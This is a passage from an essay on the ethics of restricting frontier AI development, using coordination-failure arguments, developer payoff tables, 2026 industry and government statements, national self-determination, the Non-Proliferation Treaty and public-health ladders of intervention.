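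Promises can be useful even without an enforcer. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with making many departments cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. He thinks embarrassment is a real incentive when a target is ambitious but achievable. One of OpenAI's new rules is also well structured, because it has a clear trigger and staff don't have to decide under pressure whether a pause would be worth the money. According to Forlini, staff must immediately pause a training run if monitoring software raises an alarm about it and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

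Embarrassment is much less likely to hold a company to its promise when stopping is expensive. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's highest security standards might require a pause of years. At a constant weekly cost, a two-year pause would be 52 times as expensive as OpenAI's two weeks, and the company would probably also fall behind its competitors. The embarrassment of breaking the promise would not grow nearly as much. Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading company would stop on its own for a significant time, and OpenAI's short, partial pauses don't refute him. OpenAI now wants shared rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

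A government can solve this problem for companies, because it can punish them for breaking the rules. But it then faces Hobbes's problem, since a legislature that passes a pause can repeal it. The legislature can at least make repeal slower, for example by requiring two votes a year apart. The delay would give voters time to recover from a panic or a burst of enthusiasm, and if they still wanted to go ahead, it would be hard to say that they were acting on a passing mood. But the delay would hold only while the legislature obeyed its own rule, and a government that thought a rival country was about to win the race would be under great pressure to break it.

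## Coordination failure as a reason for limits that is not paternalistic

An AI company that pauses alone may only fall behind, even if it and all its rivals would prefer that everyone paused. Mill described factory workers in much the same position in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He supposed that cutting everyone's working day from ten hours to nine would leave wages as high, or nearly as high, and that the workers knew this. Even so, a man who insisted on nine hours while others worked ten would lose his job or a tenth of his pay. An agreement among all the workers wouldn't be enough, because each could gain by working longer, and would gain more if more of the others kept to it. Mill concluded that they might need a law, which would "give effect to" their judgement of their own interests rather than overrule it.

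Mill uses the nine-hour day as an example, not a proposal. It illustrates one of his exceptions to the general rule that governments should leave people to run their own affairs. His workers face a coordination failure, in which each party, acting alone, does something they would all prefer nobody did.

### Helmets and duels

The economist Thomas Schelling found a coordination failure in professional ice hockey. When he wrote about it in 1973, few players in the National Hockey League wore helmets, although a fractured skull had nearly killed one player, Ted Green, a few years earlier. A bareheaded player could see a little better, and a player in a helmet risked looking timid. Schelling quoted Don Awrey, a player who called it foolish not to wear a helmet but went without one because the other players did. Awrey said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets.

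In Arneson's example of duelling, which Grill discusses in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, a man who receives a challenge may prefer fighting to the disgrace of refusing, and still wish that nobody could challenge him. A ban gives him a respectable excuse to refuse. Grill's general point is that there are options a person would like to have, but would much rather nobody had than everybody, such as dumping waste in the city park.

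Dworkin's 1971 essay considers a law that limits the working week to forty hours. Some people call it paternalistic, arguing that employees who wanted shorter hours could have agreed on them without a law. Dworkin replies that each employee may gain by breaking the rule while the others keep it, so compulsion can be the only feasible way to get a benefit they all recognise.

In all these cases, each party, if assured that the others would keep the limit, would rather have a rule that binds everyone, themselves included, than no rule. They wouldn't necessarily keep the limit voluntarily, and many of Mill's workers would go back to ten hours if they could get away with it. But a worker who would vote for the rule can't complain that somebody else has decided what is good for him, even if he is later caught breaking it.

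Motorcycle helmet laws fail this test because a rider can wear a helmet whatever other riders do, and it will protect him just as well. If he prefers to ride without one, a promise that everyone else will wear one gives him no reason to change his mind. As Dworkin points out, he probably values his own safety, but he underestimates the danger or cares more about riding bareheaded. So people have to want the rule itself, not just agree that it protects something valuable.

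### Two developers

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to race to superintelligence or wait for better safety research, with risks taken from Carlsmith's example of two countries. Each thinks its own system would have a 50% chance of causing extinction if it finished first, and its rival's a 60% chance, though at least one of them must be wrong about being safer. If both wait, the chance falls to 10%.

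Let winning the race be worth 100 to a company, extinction 0, and losing to a rival L. If both wait, they share the gains, which is worth the average of winning and losing. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values are then:

- Both wait: 0.9 × (100 + L)/2
- It races while its rival waits: 0.5 × 100
- Both race: half of 0.5 × 100, plus half of 0.4 × L
- It waits while its rival races: 0.4 × L

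In the first column of the table, a company thinks losing would be as bad as extinction, so L is 0. In the second, L is 20. In the third, a sceptic also puts L at 0 but thinks that the risk is 2% whatever anybody does and that waiting would lose a tenth of the benefits.

| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 45 | 54 | 44 |
| It races, its rival waits | 50 | 50 | 98 |
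| Both race | 25 | 29 | 49 |
| It waits, its rival races | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is better by 5 if the rival waits and by 25 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 25 each, when they could have had 45. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait won't solve it, because each company does better by breaking the promise, but a penalty for racing can. If the penalty is more than 5, a company will wait as long as it expects its rival to wait, and if it is more than 25, the company will wait whatever its rival does. Both companies would vote for such a penalty, so it isn't paternalistic towards either.

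In the second column, a company does best to wait if its rival waits, because 54 is more than 50. This is an assurance game, which Carlsmith calls a stag hunt. Only the company's attitude to losing has changed, and the risks are the same. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once L is above about 11. Awrey was in an assurance game if he would have worn a helmet whenever the others did, while a player who wanted every advantage would have been in a prisoner's dilemma.

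Companies in an assurance game need evidence about each other more than they need penalties, but they need good evidence. If q is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is better when

54q + 8(1 − q) > 50q + 29(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 84%. More rivals make this harder. If a company has four rivals, each of them 95% likely to wait, the chance that all four do is only about 81%. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can also be self-fulfilling here, because a company that assumes its rivals will race has a good reason to race too.

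### A company that would race anyway

The sceptic prefers both companies racing (49) to both waiting (44). If the other company has the values in the second column, it will race too, because waiting alone would give it 8 instead of 29. The sceptic would vote against a law that made both companies wait, even though the situation looks just like a prisoner's dilemma to an outsider. The law would raise the cautious company's result from 29 to 54 but, by the sceptic's own estimate, lower the sceptic's from 49 to 44.

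Such a law overrides the sceptical company's judgement, so lawmakers can't defend it to that company as the solution to a coordination failure. The law still isn't paternalistic if they pass it to stop the company from endangering the other company and the public, because that is preventing harm to others. It is paternalistic towards the sceptical company's staff if the aim is to save them from dying in a catastrophe they don't believe will happen.

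When the hockey league made helmets compulsory in 1979, it could easily accommodate sceptics by exempting players who already had professional contracts. A veteran who played without a helmet mostly put himself at risk. An AI law can't include a similar exemption, because one exempt company could endanger everyone.

### What developers asked for in 2026

Much of what AI developers said in 2026 resembles the complaint of Mill's workers. In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter asks for the tools to slow AI development but not for a slowdown, so a signature shows only that the signer wants the option. Some signatories wanted more. Axios quotes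 Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI is increasingly speeding up the development of AI, and a more capable version of the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety.

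His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most if the companies are in an assurance game, because evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals were really waiting.

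Other company leaders agreed within hours. Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Later that month, technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

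In November, Amodei (2026) gave more specifics in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models generally. The speed limit would be a waiting period in which a company could not use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would start with 14 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

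Olle Häggström was close to speechless at the 14-day wait. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, near the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wants. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

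ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Speeding up while calling for limits is not necessarily hypocritical. A worker can campaign for a nine-hour day and still work ten hours until the law passes. Similarly, a company in a prisoner's dilemma would take the steps that put it at little disadvantage and ask for a law to require the rest.

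But a company that never intended to slow down could say the same things, since it can safely promise restraint on a condition that nobody expects to be met. A more convincing promise would name the rivals and the number of days. For example, Anthropic could commit in writing to a 90-day wait that took effect automatically once OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same commitment. If they never did, Anthropic would not have to wait, so refusing to make the promise would suggest that it did not intend to slow down.

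Support for one limit doesn't imply support for a stricter one. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks companies can build AI safely and authoritarian states must not develop it first. He would vote for a waiting period but against the Sanders and Casar bill. The developers' statements are therefore good evidence that a waiting period would carry out their wishes, but no evidence that a permanent ban would.

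### The charge of regulatory capture

When companies ask for rules that bind themselves, critics may suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Amodei mentions in his September essay that Anthropic has faced this accusation for supporting regulation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. In response to their column, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that protect their market position and keep out new competitors. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture" only because big business created the rules in the first place.

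In September, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks suggested the two companies could avoid superintelligence by simply agreeing not to build it. Sacks objected to suspending competition law so that they could "form a cartel", and to replacing product liability with an approval process.

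Mill would reply to the first point that an agreement isn't enough if every party gains by breaking it. Sacks has a stronger case if the companies are in an assurance game, where an agreement with good inspection might hold. But competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products, so he is recommending an agreement while opposing the change that would make it safe to sign.

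His worry about a cartel is more serious. Two bakers who both want to charge more but keep undercutting each other are also in a coordination failure. Both would vote for a law that fixed a high price for bread, so the law would not be paternalistic towards either of them, but their customers would have to pay that price. A limit that all the parties want respects their judgement, but it may still be unfair to other people.

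The charge of capture is stronger against some of the proposed rules than others. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier slows the leading companies most and gives smaller ones time to catch up. An approval process favors the leading companies if the paperwork costs a start-up as much as it costs Anthropic. Amodei's November plan responds directly to Sacks on liability by proposing terms that a company seeking protection from competitors and courts would be unlikely to request. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws.

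Even when everybody slows down, it matters who is ahead, because a leader may like a rule that preserves the current order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Altman's support counts against explaining the proposal by Anthropic's lead, because Karpf thinks OpenAI was losing to Anthropic at the time. But OpenAI is still one of the largest companies, and start-ups that hope to overtake both may view the proposal differently.

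### Opponents who would not slow down even if everyone did

Some opponents do not think there is a coordination failure to solve. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggests that fears of AI harming people are overblown and says, "I think this is becoming a panic." *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes President Trump as "all gas, no brakes", with no interest in hand-wringing about dystopian risks. Better inspection of the other companies gives people with this view, like the sceptic in the table, no reason to support a limit, because they were never worried about what a race would lead to.

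They are easy to confuse with people who oppose a slowdown only because they fear China would ignore it. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would support a limit if inspectors could prove that China was keeping it. Somebody who says yes wants the same thing as the developers and lacks assurance. Somebody who says no disagrees about the danger or about how much the benefits are worth, and supporters of a limit have to persuade or outvote them. (A state that refuses to join raises the separate question of whether others may impose a limit on it.)

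### People outside the agreement

Developers can speak only for themselves, and many of the people who would gain from faster AI are not developers. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, then during an extra year or two of safety work, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. Like the bakers' customers, these patients would bear the burden of an agreement between companies, although they would also share in the protection if the danger is real.

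A patient who would rather take the risk is not in a coordination failure with anybody. He wants faster AI whether or not other patients get it, and waiting would be no better for him if they waited too. Making him wait for his own good would still be paternalistic, even if every AI company asked for the delay.

The difference is clearer with a less dangerous product, such as AI companions. Suppose several companies each make their companion more flattering than they would like because an honest one would lose customers. All of them would welcome a legal limit on flattery, and so would some users, who know they spend too long with the product and can't stop. But other users enjoy the flattery, know exactly what it is, and can stop whenever they like. If the legislature imposes the limit partly to improve those people's lives, the same law solves a coordination failure for the companies and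 treats some of their customers paternalistically.

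## Self-determination of peoples and bans imposed from outside

Rival companies can ask their government to hold them all to the same limit, but countries have no government above them. If most of the world agreed to ban superintelligence and one country refused, stopping that country would override the decision of a whole people, who might complain that foreigners had no business deciding what was good for them.

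### Individuals or a people

This complaint has a basis in law. In 1966 the United Nations adopted two human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Both begin with the same article, which gives all peoples a right of self-determination. Under that right, they "freely determine their political status" and freely pursue their development. Neither covenant defines what counts as a people.

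Philosophers disagree about who holds the claim to self-determination. Some think only individuals do, and that a people's claim is shorthand for its members' claims to run their own lives. Others think a people can act as a group and has a claim of its own. Suppose 70% of a country's residents want to ban superintelligence, its parliament votes against a ban, and a foreign coalition imposes one. On the individual view, only the other 30% can complain that they were overridden. On the collective view, the people as a whole can complain, because outsiders made a decision that belonged to it, even though most of its members like the result.

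*Revolution and Intervention* (Renzo) supports the collective account with the example of a colonial power that respects its subjects' basic rights. Most of us still object to its rule, and Renzo thinks the best explanation is that it violates the colony's self-determination. An individualist could reply that each colonial subject has lost a vote, but people sometimes prefer a local ruler who gives them no vote either. *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* (McMahan 1996) quotes a character in a Graham Greene novel who opposes the Haitian dictator "Papa Doc" Duvalier but might fight for him if American marines invaded, because "At least he's Haitian."

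Renzo also draws on Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group's will is more than the sum of its members' wills, partly because adding up votes can produce a contradiction. Suppose a parliament has three equal parties, which all agree that it should ban superintelligence if the technology is dangerous and a ban would work, and otherwise not.

| | Is it dangerous? | Would a ban work? | Ban it? |
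|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party B | Yes | No | No |
| Party C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each party's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers are jointly inconsistent. The parliament could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and accepting the answer they imply for the third. It would then ban superintelligence even though two of its three parties oppose a ban.

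This shows that a group can have a position of its own, but not that outsiders should respect it, since a company's board can reach a position in the same way. The moral reason to respect a group's position has to come from its members. Renzo finds it in the way people combine their efforts when they vote, pay taxes and argue about public affairs, and McMahan in how much it matters to people to live together by values they share, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. A foreign ban makes voting and arguing pointless on one question, which is a loss even to voters who would have chosen the ban.

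### Mill on intervention and empire

Mill published "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" in 1859, the same year as *On Liberty*. In it, he opposed going to war to free a people from its own rulers. He argued that people who won't fight for freedom don't value it enough to keep it, so freedom given to them by foreigners won't last. He made an exception for cases where another foreign power was already supporting the tyrant.

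These rules applied only between "civilised" nations. Mill thought "barbarians" could not be relied on to return good treatment and would probably benefit from conquest. In his view they had no rights as nations, except to treatment that would prepare them to become nations. *On Liberty* makes the same exclusion: "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. Mill had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and his essay on non-intervention defends Britain's annexation of the Indian kingdom of Awadh in 1856. Resentment of the annexation helped cause the rebellion of 1857.

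Mill's two conditions did not restrain colonial powers, because each power judged for itself whether it had met them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers promised to look after the moral and material well-being of Africans. Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo under that promise, and his forced-labour regime led to millions of deaths. In 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected this justification for colonial rule, declaring that a lack of preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

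When a government calls other countries too immature for advanced AI, it uses an argument that has this history. The government might be right about a particular danger, but other countries have good reason not to let it decide who is fit to have the technology, especially if it always judges itself fit.

### Walzer and McMahan

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer defended a strict rule against intervention that protects every people, without Mill's exclusion. As McMahan explains, Walzer allows outsiders to help a community that is fighting to secede, to counter another foreign intervention, and to stop massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. A people under ordinary oppression may rebel, but outsiders may not invade on its behalf.

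McMahan thinks this gives governments too much protection. He argues that a people's right to self-determination, like a person's right to autonomy, mainly covers choices that concern itself. Describing a government that persecutes a minority as a single self harming itself takes "the fiction of a collective self too literally". In some civil wars, two communities each try to rule the other, so there may be no single people whose decision outsiders could violate. McMahan still accepts that most invasions are wrong for other reasons, including that they tend to be brutal and self-interested.

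Lee (2010), in *Humanitarian Intervention*, notes that one could see humanitarian interventions as paternalism between states, in which outsiders rescue a state from harming itself. This view works only if the state is a kind of super-individual. When a government is killing its citizens, outsiders who stop it are protecting some people from others, and the victims usually want the help.

Likewise, if a majority in a country wanted to launch superintelligence and a minority didn't, outsiders who stopped the launch to protect the minority would not be acting paternalistically. Renzo would object that a people keeps its right to settle its own affairs even when its government has lost the right to rule. Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman reply that the majority could then block the rescue of a minority whose rights it was violating. Their reply seems right if the launch could kill the minority.

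### Interference without force

Barnett (2015), in *Paternalism and Global Governance*, argues that paternalism makes people more uneasy between countries than between individuals, because countries share less of a community and are less equal. He calls global paternalism strong or weak according to how controlling it is, not whether it corrects people's ends or only their means. He asks whether the paternalist uses force or information, interferes widely or narrowly, wants to prevent harm or to emancipate people, relies on faith or evidence, and answers to anyone else. Global paternalism today is mostly weak and seldom uses force, though it is also seldom accountable to the people it affects.

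If foreign powers imposed an AI ban on a people for its own good, they would be mixing the weak and strong kinds of paternalism. The ban would cover only one technology and aim to prevent harm, which is typical of the weak kind, but threats of force would belong to the strong kind. The evidence for the ban would consist largely of forecasts that experts dispute, and the people living under it could not vote out the foreign governments that enforced it.

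Wu (2023), in *Challenging Paternalistic Interference*, argues that benevolent pressure can wrong a people even without force. Wu imagines China threatening sanctions unless the United States legalises abortion and bans guns nationwide, to protect Americans' rights. Even Americans who favour both policies might well resent the demand. Wu worries that the kind motive may be a pretext, and that powerful countries often wrongly assume they know best. Even when they do know best, Wu argues, a good policy should come from the people who will live under it.

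Foreign pressure can also backfire. Wu worked for an LGBTQ education group in China and writes that vocal American support for the cause made the group's work harder by attracting official suspicion. A foreign campaign against superintelligence could similarly make building it a patriotic project.

### How a few powers could enforce a ban

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion over matters a state may decide freely. Wu explains that lawyers usually take these to be the matters international law doesn't regulate. A country that signed a treaty against superintelligence could therefore no longer call the subject purely domestic.

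Countries do not always sign treaties freely. A treaty is void if a country signed it under an unlawful threat of force, but this rule doesn't clearly cover economic pressure. A small country that signs to keep its supply of computer chips has consented in law, though it may have had no acceptable alternative.

Export controls can restrict a country that has signed no treaty accepting them. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not treat an American trade embargo and a 90% cut in Nicaragua's sugar import quota as unlawful intervention. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close partners almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips, capped sales to most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, and kept restrictions on rivals such as China. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. The rule ranked countries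 by how far the US government trusted them, but it wasn't paternalistic, because its defenders had cited American national security.

One could reply that no country has a right to buy another's chips. This is convincing when there are other sellers, but less so for the most advanced chips, because the Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print them.

Some advocates of a ban would go as far as using military force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

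### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known precedent for denying most countries a technology is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being. All other members promise never to acquire any, and accept inspections. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

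The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is mostly not paternalistic, because its members agreed to it and because the main reason to stop a country from getting nuclear weapons is that it might use them against others. India complained of unequal treatment. After the country's 1998 nuclear tests, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid".

In 1999, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined Western arguments against the spread of nuclear weapons, including claims that poorer countries can't afford the weapons, lack the technical skill to keep them safe, and lack the political maturity to control them. The first claim is paternalistic if the worry is that a country will waste its own money. The other two concern other people's safety, but Gusterson argued that the nuclear powers had similar failings, including accidents.

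The treaty's bargain is under strain. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) recounts how a conference to review the treaty in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the bargain. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be as many as 25 by the 1970s. The treaty is not the only reason he was wrong.

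A ban on superintelligence could be fairer than this, because it could bind every country equally before any had built a superintelligence. But the leading countries would keep their lead in AI below the forbidden level, and if they exempted their own military laboratories, they would recreate the treaty's two classes of country. Sharing the peaceful benefits would also be harder. Inspectors can check whether a country is diverting uranium from its power stations, but the skills that make an AI system useful for medical research may also make it useful for building more powerful AI.

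### What other governments have asked for

Pakistan, which stayed out of the nuclear treaty, has made a similar complaint about AI. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that pacing AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his warning that a safety agenda could be used to exclude countries if a few set the pace and held the others back. Dar argued that because everyone bears the risk, "a handful of companies or capitals" should not decide how to manage it.

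Other governments care more about controlling their own technology. In July 2025 the BRICS countries, which include China, Brazil, India and Ethiopia, defended each country's right to regulate AI for itself. According to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, similarly spoke at the UN General Assembly in 2026 of the "right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected on behalf of individuals instead, saying that regulation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". A ban that a country joined freely could satisfy Jaishankar but not Milei.

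Many governments mainly want access and a say in the rules. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), a Pakistani magazine feature, asks whether such countries will own AI or rent it. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Nigeria was more hostile to restrictions. Its vice president said the country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia".

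How much a ban would cost these countries depends on its scope. Dunya News cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade. The World Bank is more optimistic, but says countries first need better electricity, internet connections and skills. Most of those gains could probably come from AI well short of superintelligence, so a narrow ban need not prevent them. A ban as broad as the American bill's "precursor" clause could take away models these countries hoped to use.

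Governments also make these claims, and Renzo's distinction between a state and its people applies here. A minister who demands sovereignty over AI may want it for surveillance that most citizens would reject.

### Dangers that cross borders

The best reply to these complaints is that self-determination covers a people's own affairs, and a system that could kill people everywhere affects more than the country that builds it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that such a danger "does not respect the borders we defend" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). McMahan does not count defending one country against another's aggression as intervention. An uncontrolled launch of such a system might not be aggression, because the country would not be trying to hurt anyone, but it could still kill people in neighbouring countries.

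This reply justifies only restrictions that protect outsiders. Lee considers a theory on which a humanitarian crisis justifies intervention because refugees destabilise neighbouring countries. He objects that the neighbours could then seal their borders and abandon the victims. For AI, the same reasoning sets a sensible limit on outside restrictions. If a country can keep a risky system from affecting anyone abroad, foreigners cannot justify restricting it as self-defence. A belief that the country's citizens are too lonely would not entitle foreigners to ban its AI companions either.

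The reply is also weaker for bombing than for treaties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* describes the usual analogy with individuals, who may use deadly force in proportion to a threat that is imminent and unavoidable. A half-built data centre is seldom an imminent threat, and bombing it could be disproportionate. Suppose a project adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, which is 80 million expected deaths, and a strike would halve that added risk. If the strike also carried a 2% risk of a nuclear war that killed two billion people, it would cause as many expected deaths as it prevented.

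Countries also disagree about the risk, and a powerful country that relies on its own estimate is judging a dispute in which it has a stake. It would be more credible if it accepted the inspections it demands of others, stopped its own projects first, and let countries without an AI industry help assess the evidence.

### Whether humanity is a people

Supporters of a worldwide ban sometimes describe it as humanity's own decision. If humanity were a self-determining people, a country that refused to join would be like an outvoted citizen.

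McMahan's account makes it doubtful that self-determination applies to humanity as a whole. He thinks it matters only for groups that wish to live together and have the right kind of unity, such as a shared culture or a commitment to common political institutions. It does not matter for left-handed people, or for the Swedes and the Japanese taken together. Humanity has little of this unity, but it does have a weaker kind that McMahan also recognises, because people who are bound to share a future have some claim to decide it among themselves. That claim would be strongest against rule by machines, since they would be the first rulers from outside humanity.

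Humanity also has no institution through which to decide. In the UN General Assembly, Barbados and India each have one vote, though India has about 5,000 times as many people, and the assembly's resolutions are mostly non-binding. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but each of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons can veto them. One of the five, the United States, rejected international controls on AI at the council's September meeting.

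Newer bodies only advise or discuss. The first UN dialogue on AI between governments opened in Geneva in July 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres said that companies were deploying the technology faster than anyone "can keep up" (The News International's *UN Chief warns AI is outpacing the world's ability to govern it*, 2026). In September, Finland and Norway called for independent testing of the most powerful models and for governments to explore a new international institution. Jahangir and Hendrix report that 22 leaders supported the call at the start.

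For now, a worldwide ban would be an agreement among many peoples rather than the decision of a single people. Countries that joined would be bound by it because they had consented. To stop a country that hadn't joined, a coalition would have to show that the country was endangering everyone else, since it could not claim that humanity had outvoted the country.

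## Public health restrictions as a model for limits on AI

Governments already restrict their own populations to save lives, mostly on public health grounds. For decades they have required seat belts, taxed cigarettes and kept untested medicines off the market, so there is plenty of evidence about what such restrictions achieve and how people come to see them. Supporters of limits on AI could treat superintelligence as another hazard that warrants restrictions of this kind.

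### Small benefits for many people

Prevention differs from treating a patient who is already ill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* explains, people bear most of the burdens of prevention now, while the benefits come later and go to people nobody can identify in advance.

In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox, in which a measure that does a population a lot of good may offer little to each person who takes part. Suppose 50 million people travel by car and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash in any year, which makes 5,000 deaths a year. If seat belts would prevent 40% of those deaths, a law that gets everyone to wear one saves 2,000 lives a year. But it lowers each traveller's risk of death by only 1 in 25,000 a year, or about 1 in 500 over 50 years.

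Rose also showed why helping only the people at highest risk often isn't enough. Suppose one million people have a 1% chance of getting a disease and 49 million have a 0.1% chance. The first group will have 10,000 cases and the second 49,000. Halving the risk in the first group prevents 5,000 cases, while cutting everybody's risk by a fifth prevents 11,800. This is the reasoning behind measures such as water fluoridation, which do a little for everyone.

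A public health restriction can leave some people worse off. Parry, Tahzib and Begon, in *Perspectives on Paternalism and Public Health*, give the example of a smoker who would never have fallen ill but still pays the tobacco tax. In a few crashes, a seat belt causes an injury. But nobody knows beforehand who these people will be, so a government can tell each person that the measure improves their chances.

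### The intervention ladder

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology, ranks health policies by how far they intrude on people's choices. Its ladder, published in *Public health* (2007), has eight rungs, from doing nothing to removing choice altogether. The last column of this table adds comparable AI measures. Companies or legislators have proposed some of these, and the rest are only illustrations.

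| Rung | Health example | AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | Tracking a disease | Recording AI incidents |
| Provide information | Campaigns to eat more fruit and vegetables | Publishing risk assessments |
| Enable choice | Help to stop smoking | Building the tools for a slowdown |
| Change the default | A healthy side dish unless the customer asks for chips | Training that stops on an alarm unless staff show that the alarm is false |
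| Offer incentives | Tax breaks for cycling to work | Government contracts for companies that pass outside audits |
| Impose disincentives | Cigarette taxes | Liability for damage a model causes |
| Restrict choice | Removing unhealthy ingredients from food | A waiting period, or approval before release |
| Eliminate choice | Compulsory isolation of infectious patients | A ban on developing superintelligence |

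The more intrusive a public health measure is, the stronger the justification a government needs. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggests three tests: whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure would achieve it, and whether a less intrusive measure would work well enough. Doing nothing also needs a justification, because people may die as a result. If the danger is real, a ban on superintelligence easily passes the first test. It passes the second only if other countries stop as well, and the third only if safety standards wouldn't work well enough.

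A measure's place on the ladder doesn't show whether it is paternalistic. Isolating infectious patients is on the top rung, but it is done to protect other people. Health warnings are near the bottom, yet Parry and colleagues point out that it may be paternalistic to press information on people who don't want it.

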